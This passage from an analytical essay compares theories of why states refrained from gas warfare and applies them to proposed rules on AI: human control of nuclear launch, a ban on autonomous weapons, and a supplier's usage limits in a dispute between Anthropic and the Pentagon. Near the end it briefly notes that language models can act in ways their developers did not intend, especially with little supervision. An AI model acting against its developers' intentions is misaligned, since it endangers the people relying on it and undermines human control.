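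The German navy's pursuit of submarines offers a partial answer, because it suggests that a legal ban was not enough to stop a service from wanting a weapon. The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany both submarines and gas, and international rules later restricted the use of both. The navy returned to submarines as soon as it could, while the army remained lukewarm about gas. But the bans differed. The 1936 rules still allowed submarines to sink warships, so an officer could build a career on submarines without planning to break the law, whereas an officer who specialized in gas was preparing for something his government had promised not to start.

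Both theories predict that armies would neglect gas, so the neglect cannot settle the dispute between Price and Legro. It would help to know how often officers who wanted gas gave up because the law or public opinion made their case hopeless, and how often officers rejected it on professional grounds alone. The German account supports Price, but it is a recollection published after the war, and it describes the law as only a partial cause. Price acknowledges that Legro does not dismiss the prohibition entirely.

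### The advantage of an all-or-nothing rule

Price's point that a ban on all gas left a government no excuse resembles an earlier argument by the economist Thomas Schelling in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies can seldom negotiate during a war, so they need limits that both can recognize without talking. A ban on all gas is easier to recognize than a rule allowing some, which would require both sides to settle how much, where and against whom.

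Legro does not accept that this sets gas apart. His ratings already account for clarity, and the submarine protocol set out quite precisely what a captain had to do before sinking a merchant ship, but that did not protect merchant ships.

The way the submarine rules broke down nevertheless supports Schelling. The protocol withdrew protection from a ship that resisted, so the German navy could present a radio call for help as resistance and then move on to the next exception. It never had to announce that it was abandoning the whole rule. The ban on gas offered fewer such exceptions. Dill's plan to gas only invaders on British soil was an attempt to find one, but even that would have broken Britain's promise. Legro's measure of specificity captures how clearly a rule is written, but perhaps not how easily a government can loosen it gradually.

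### What the eight cases leave untested

Legro chose wartime decisions as "least likely" cases for a cultural theory, because if material pressures dominate anywhere, they should dominate in a war for survival. Desch, in *Culture Clash* (1998), criticized the wider literature to which Legro's work belongs, arguing that cultural theories are at best a useful supplement to realism and that their supporters had not chosen cases that would show which theory is better. The complaint about cases is fair for gas, since a state that feared retaliation would have behaved just like one whose army had no interest in gas. It is less fair for submarines and bombing, where the two theories make different predictions.

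Duffield, Farrell and other critics replied to Desch in *Isms and Schisms* (1999), a set of letters published with his answer. Duffield objects that Desch expects cultural theories, but not realism, to succeed in hard cases. He adds that Desch counts theories of organizations as part of realism, although they explain behaviour more by rules and procedures than by material power. Under such a broad definition, some of Legro's seven successes could count as successes for realism. Desch does allow that culture may explain more when a state's circumstances do not determine its choice. Gas fits that description, because competent officers disagreed about the value of the same weapon.

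Theo Farrell, in the same exchange, places Legro among the scholars who study norms. He defines norms as shared beliefs about who actors are and how they should behave, which easily covers a navy's idea of how submarines should be used. On this definition, Legro and Price disagree mainly about whether the shared beliefs that mattered were those of the armed services or of international society.

Legro concedes that international norms determined which weapons governments considered holding back. In 1939, for example, nobody was discussing whether both sides might refrain from using artillery. All eight of his cases involve kinds of warfare that states had already condemned, so his scores can test whether stronger norms restrained governments more than weaker ones, but not whether armies that disliked gas would have left it alone if nobody had ever condemned it. Price's argument depends on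 the answer to the second question.

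## Would norms or interests restrain the use of AI?

If Devereaux is right that armies gave up gas because it was of little use to them, the history of gas offers little hope of controlling a dangerous technology that works well. Price's account is more encouraging. In it, diplomats and lobbyists, helped by luck, turned gas from one weapon among many into one that governments are ashamed to use.

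Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth combine the two views in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the think tank CNAS. They argue that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. Whether states want it depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems. Rationalists focus on military value, and Price would add that somebody has to make a weapon seem horrible. Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, which leaves limits on particular uses.

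Scholars of norms disagree about how such limits would form. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support a ban on autonomous weapons but warn against modelling the campaign on those against landmines and blinding lasers, because autonomy is a function that many weapons can have rather than a kind of weapon. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that armed forces make norms too. When crews get used to air defences that pick targets faster than anyone can check, they change what counts as acceptable human control, and this could set a low standard before diplomats agree on one.

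### Four questions about a proposed rule

Each explanation of why states did not use gas suggests a question about a rule for AI:

- Does the forbidden use bring an advantage? (military utility)
- Can a victim detect it and answer in kind? (deterrence)
- Has the service concerned built its way of fighting around it? (organizational culture)
- Is the rule simple and categorical, so that any breach is plain to see? (the taboo)

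Governments have discussed two rules in particular. One would require that humans make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The other would ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

### Human control over nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022. A state would gain little by breaking such a promise. Automatic launch would save minutes, and might guarantee retaliation if an enemy killed the country's leaders, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that experts also warn that false or corrupted data could lead to hasty launch decisions.

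Retaliation in kind would not enforce a rule that a person must take the last step in a nuclear launch. Outsiders cannot see whether another country follows the rule, and a state that automated its own launches in reply would endanger itself as much as its enemy. Military culture probably favours the rule, since nuclear forces train to act only on authorized orders. Political leaders also have little reason to give up their authority to order a launch.

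The rule is simple if it covers only the final decision. It is harder to say who is in control when software has sorted the radar data, classified the attack as real and recommended a response, and a president has a few minutes to agree. A United Nations resolution of December 2025 covers more of this process. It calls for human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*). The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear weapons state voted for it.

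Three nuclear powers voted against a demand close to their own promise, perhaps because it covered more than the launch decision, or because they did not want other states supervising their arsenals. The votes do not mean that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles. On Legro's measures, the norm is fairly specific about the launch decision but much less specific about the steps before it. It has not faced a serious test, so its durability is unknown. Concordance is mixed, because the nuclear powers seem to agree on how to behave but object to other states demanding it. The norm is therefore weaker than the one against gas in 1939, when most great powers had ratified a treaty. Restraint is still likely, mainly because a state that broke the rule would endanger itself.

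### A ban on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have an obvious military use. A drone that finds its own target can keep attacking after an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars.

A victim would struggle to prove a breach, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft running different software. A victim with similar drones could retaliate in kind, but that threat is a weak deterrent when both sides expect to gain from using them (in the terms used earlier for gas, *g* is large). Armies that have reorganized around drones during a war also have plans, budgets and officers' careers tied to them, as the German navy did with submarines and the German army did not with gas.

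The rule isn't simple either, because autonomy comes in degrees and governments could ask for exceptions for air defence, for attacks on vehicles, or for drones that have lost contact with their pilots. The submarine rules failed because of similar exceptions. States have made some progress on wording. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

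Support for action on lethal autonomous weapons is wide. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution on them. Two years earlier there were 152 votes in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. But the 2025 resolution only asked states to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even that, and China abstained.

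The same split decided the outcome of the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, and its 128 members act by consensus, so one state can block a decision. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Early on Saturday, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They aim to develop rules within two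 years but left open whether these will be binding, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

American policy has moved away from international limits. Klare reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not ban autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

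Legro would presumably rate this norm as weak. It has a new definition but no agreed prohibition, it has not been shown to survive violations, and several of the main military powers do not support it. The norm against bombing civilians was in a similar position in 1939.

Price's history suggests a more hopeful comparison, because the failed Washington treaty supplied the wording of the Geneva Protocol. The weak text of 2026 could do the same for a later treaty. But diplomats accepted the early bans on gas because the bans seemed to change little. In 2026, by contrast, AI weapons were already in use, and Russia argued over single words because it expected them to matter.

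### Where the explanations predict different outcomes

| Explanation | Human control over launch | Ban on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military utility | Lasts while people are more reliable than machines | Fails wherever the weapons work |
| Deterrence | Gets no help from threats in kind | Lasts only between well-matched enemies who can detect a breach |
| Organizational culture | Lasts while commanders value political control | Varies from one service to another |
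| Taboo | Lasts even if machines become more reliable | Lasts only if a clear rule gains a stigma first |

Every explanation except deterrence currently predicts human control over launch, so we learn little about which one is right from the fact that states keep it. The three gas cases in Legro's table had the same problem. We would learn more if AI became clearly better than officers at telling a real attack from a false alarm. Governments would then hand over more of the decision if usefulness were all that mattered, but if there were a taboo they would refuse, even if that made them somewhat less secure.

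The best test for autonomous weapons would be a state that, like the United States in the summer of 1945, has reliable weapons and an enemy with little ability to retaliate. Restraint by such a state would be evidence for a norm. If a state used the weapons against weak enemies but not against equals, that would support deterrence, though Price could suspect that the state did not regard the weak enemies as "civilized". If two services of the same country, under the same law, differed in their restraint, that would support Legro's explanation.

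### When a supplier sets the limits

The AI company Anthropic, a supplier to the Pentagon, came into dispute with it over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

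Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Its case therefore rested partly on principle and partly on Claude's unreliability, and the argument from unreliability would weaken as the models improved.

Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the military. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides how the military may use Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that commanders cannot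 be sure they can rely on an essential system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. It found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress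 had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

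The supplier's role differs from that of the chemical firms, which promoted gas after 1918. But a single firm can restrain a military only if its rivals set the same limits. The weaker states at Geneva wanted a universal ban on gas for a similar reason. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Price might see a faint sign of a norm in the Pentagon's statement that it did not intend the forbidden uses, as he does in Iraq's denials. But the Pentagon gave up little by saying this, and it refused to make the promise binding.

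### How AI differs from gas

Governments cannot ban AI itself because it has so many civilian uses, but they could forbid particular uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach to chemicals such as chlorine and ethylene, which also have ordinary uses. It forbids turning them into weapons but lets the chemical industry keep working with them. However, a state has to make, store and deliver gas, whereas it may be able to turn a permitted AI system into a forbidden one by changing its software.

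That also makes breaches harder to prove. Inspectors can test a soil sample for tear gas, but a crashed drone may hold no evidence of who chose its target. Even suppliers may not know how their systems are used. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce its limits, which existed only in its contract. Governments also have trouble inspecting what they buy. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in the Washington case. Without reliable inspection, a state cannot be sure that its rivals are holding back, which weakens both deterrence and any agreement based on reciprocity.

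In Legro's theory, expertise helps give an armed service its influence, but private firms hold much of the expertise in AI. If engineers at a few companies understand a system better than the officers who use it, the companies' beliefs about proper use could also shape policy. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic shows how far a government may go to prevent this, at least when it can buy from other suppliers.

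Finally, an AI system may harm the state that uses it. Gas could also drift back over the men who released it, but it did not pursue goals of its own. Language models can act in ways their developers did not intend, and the California court noted that this risk grows when they work with little supervision. The risk gives a government a selfish reason for restraint, even if it feels no shame and its enemy cannot retaliate. This reason is strongest for nuclear launch, where one error could destroy the country that made it. But an army that is losing a war may accept frequent errors from a cheap drone.
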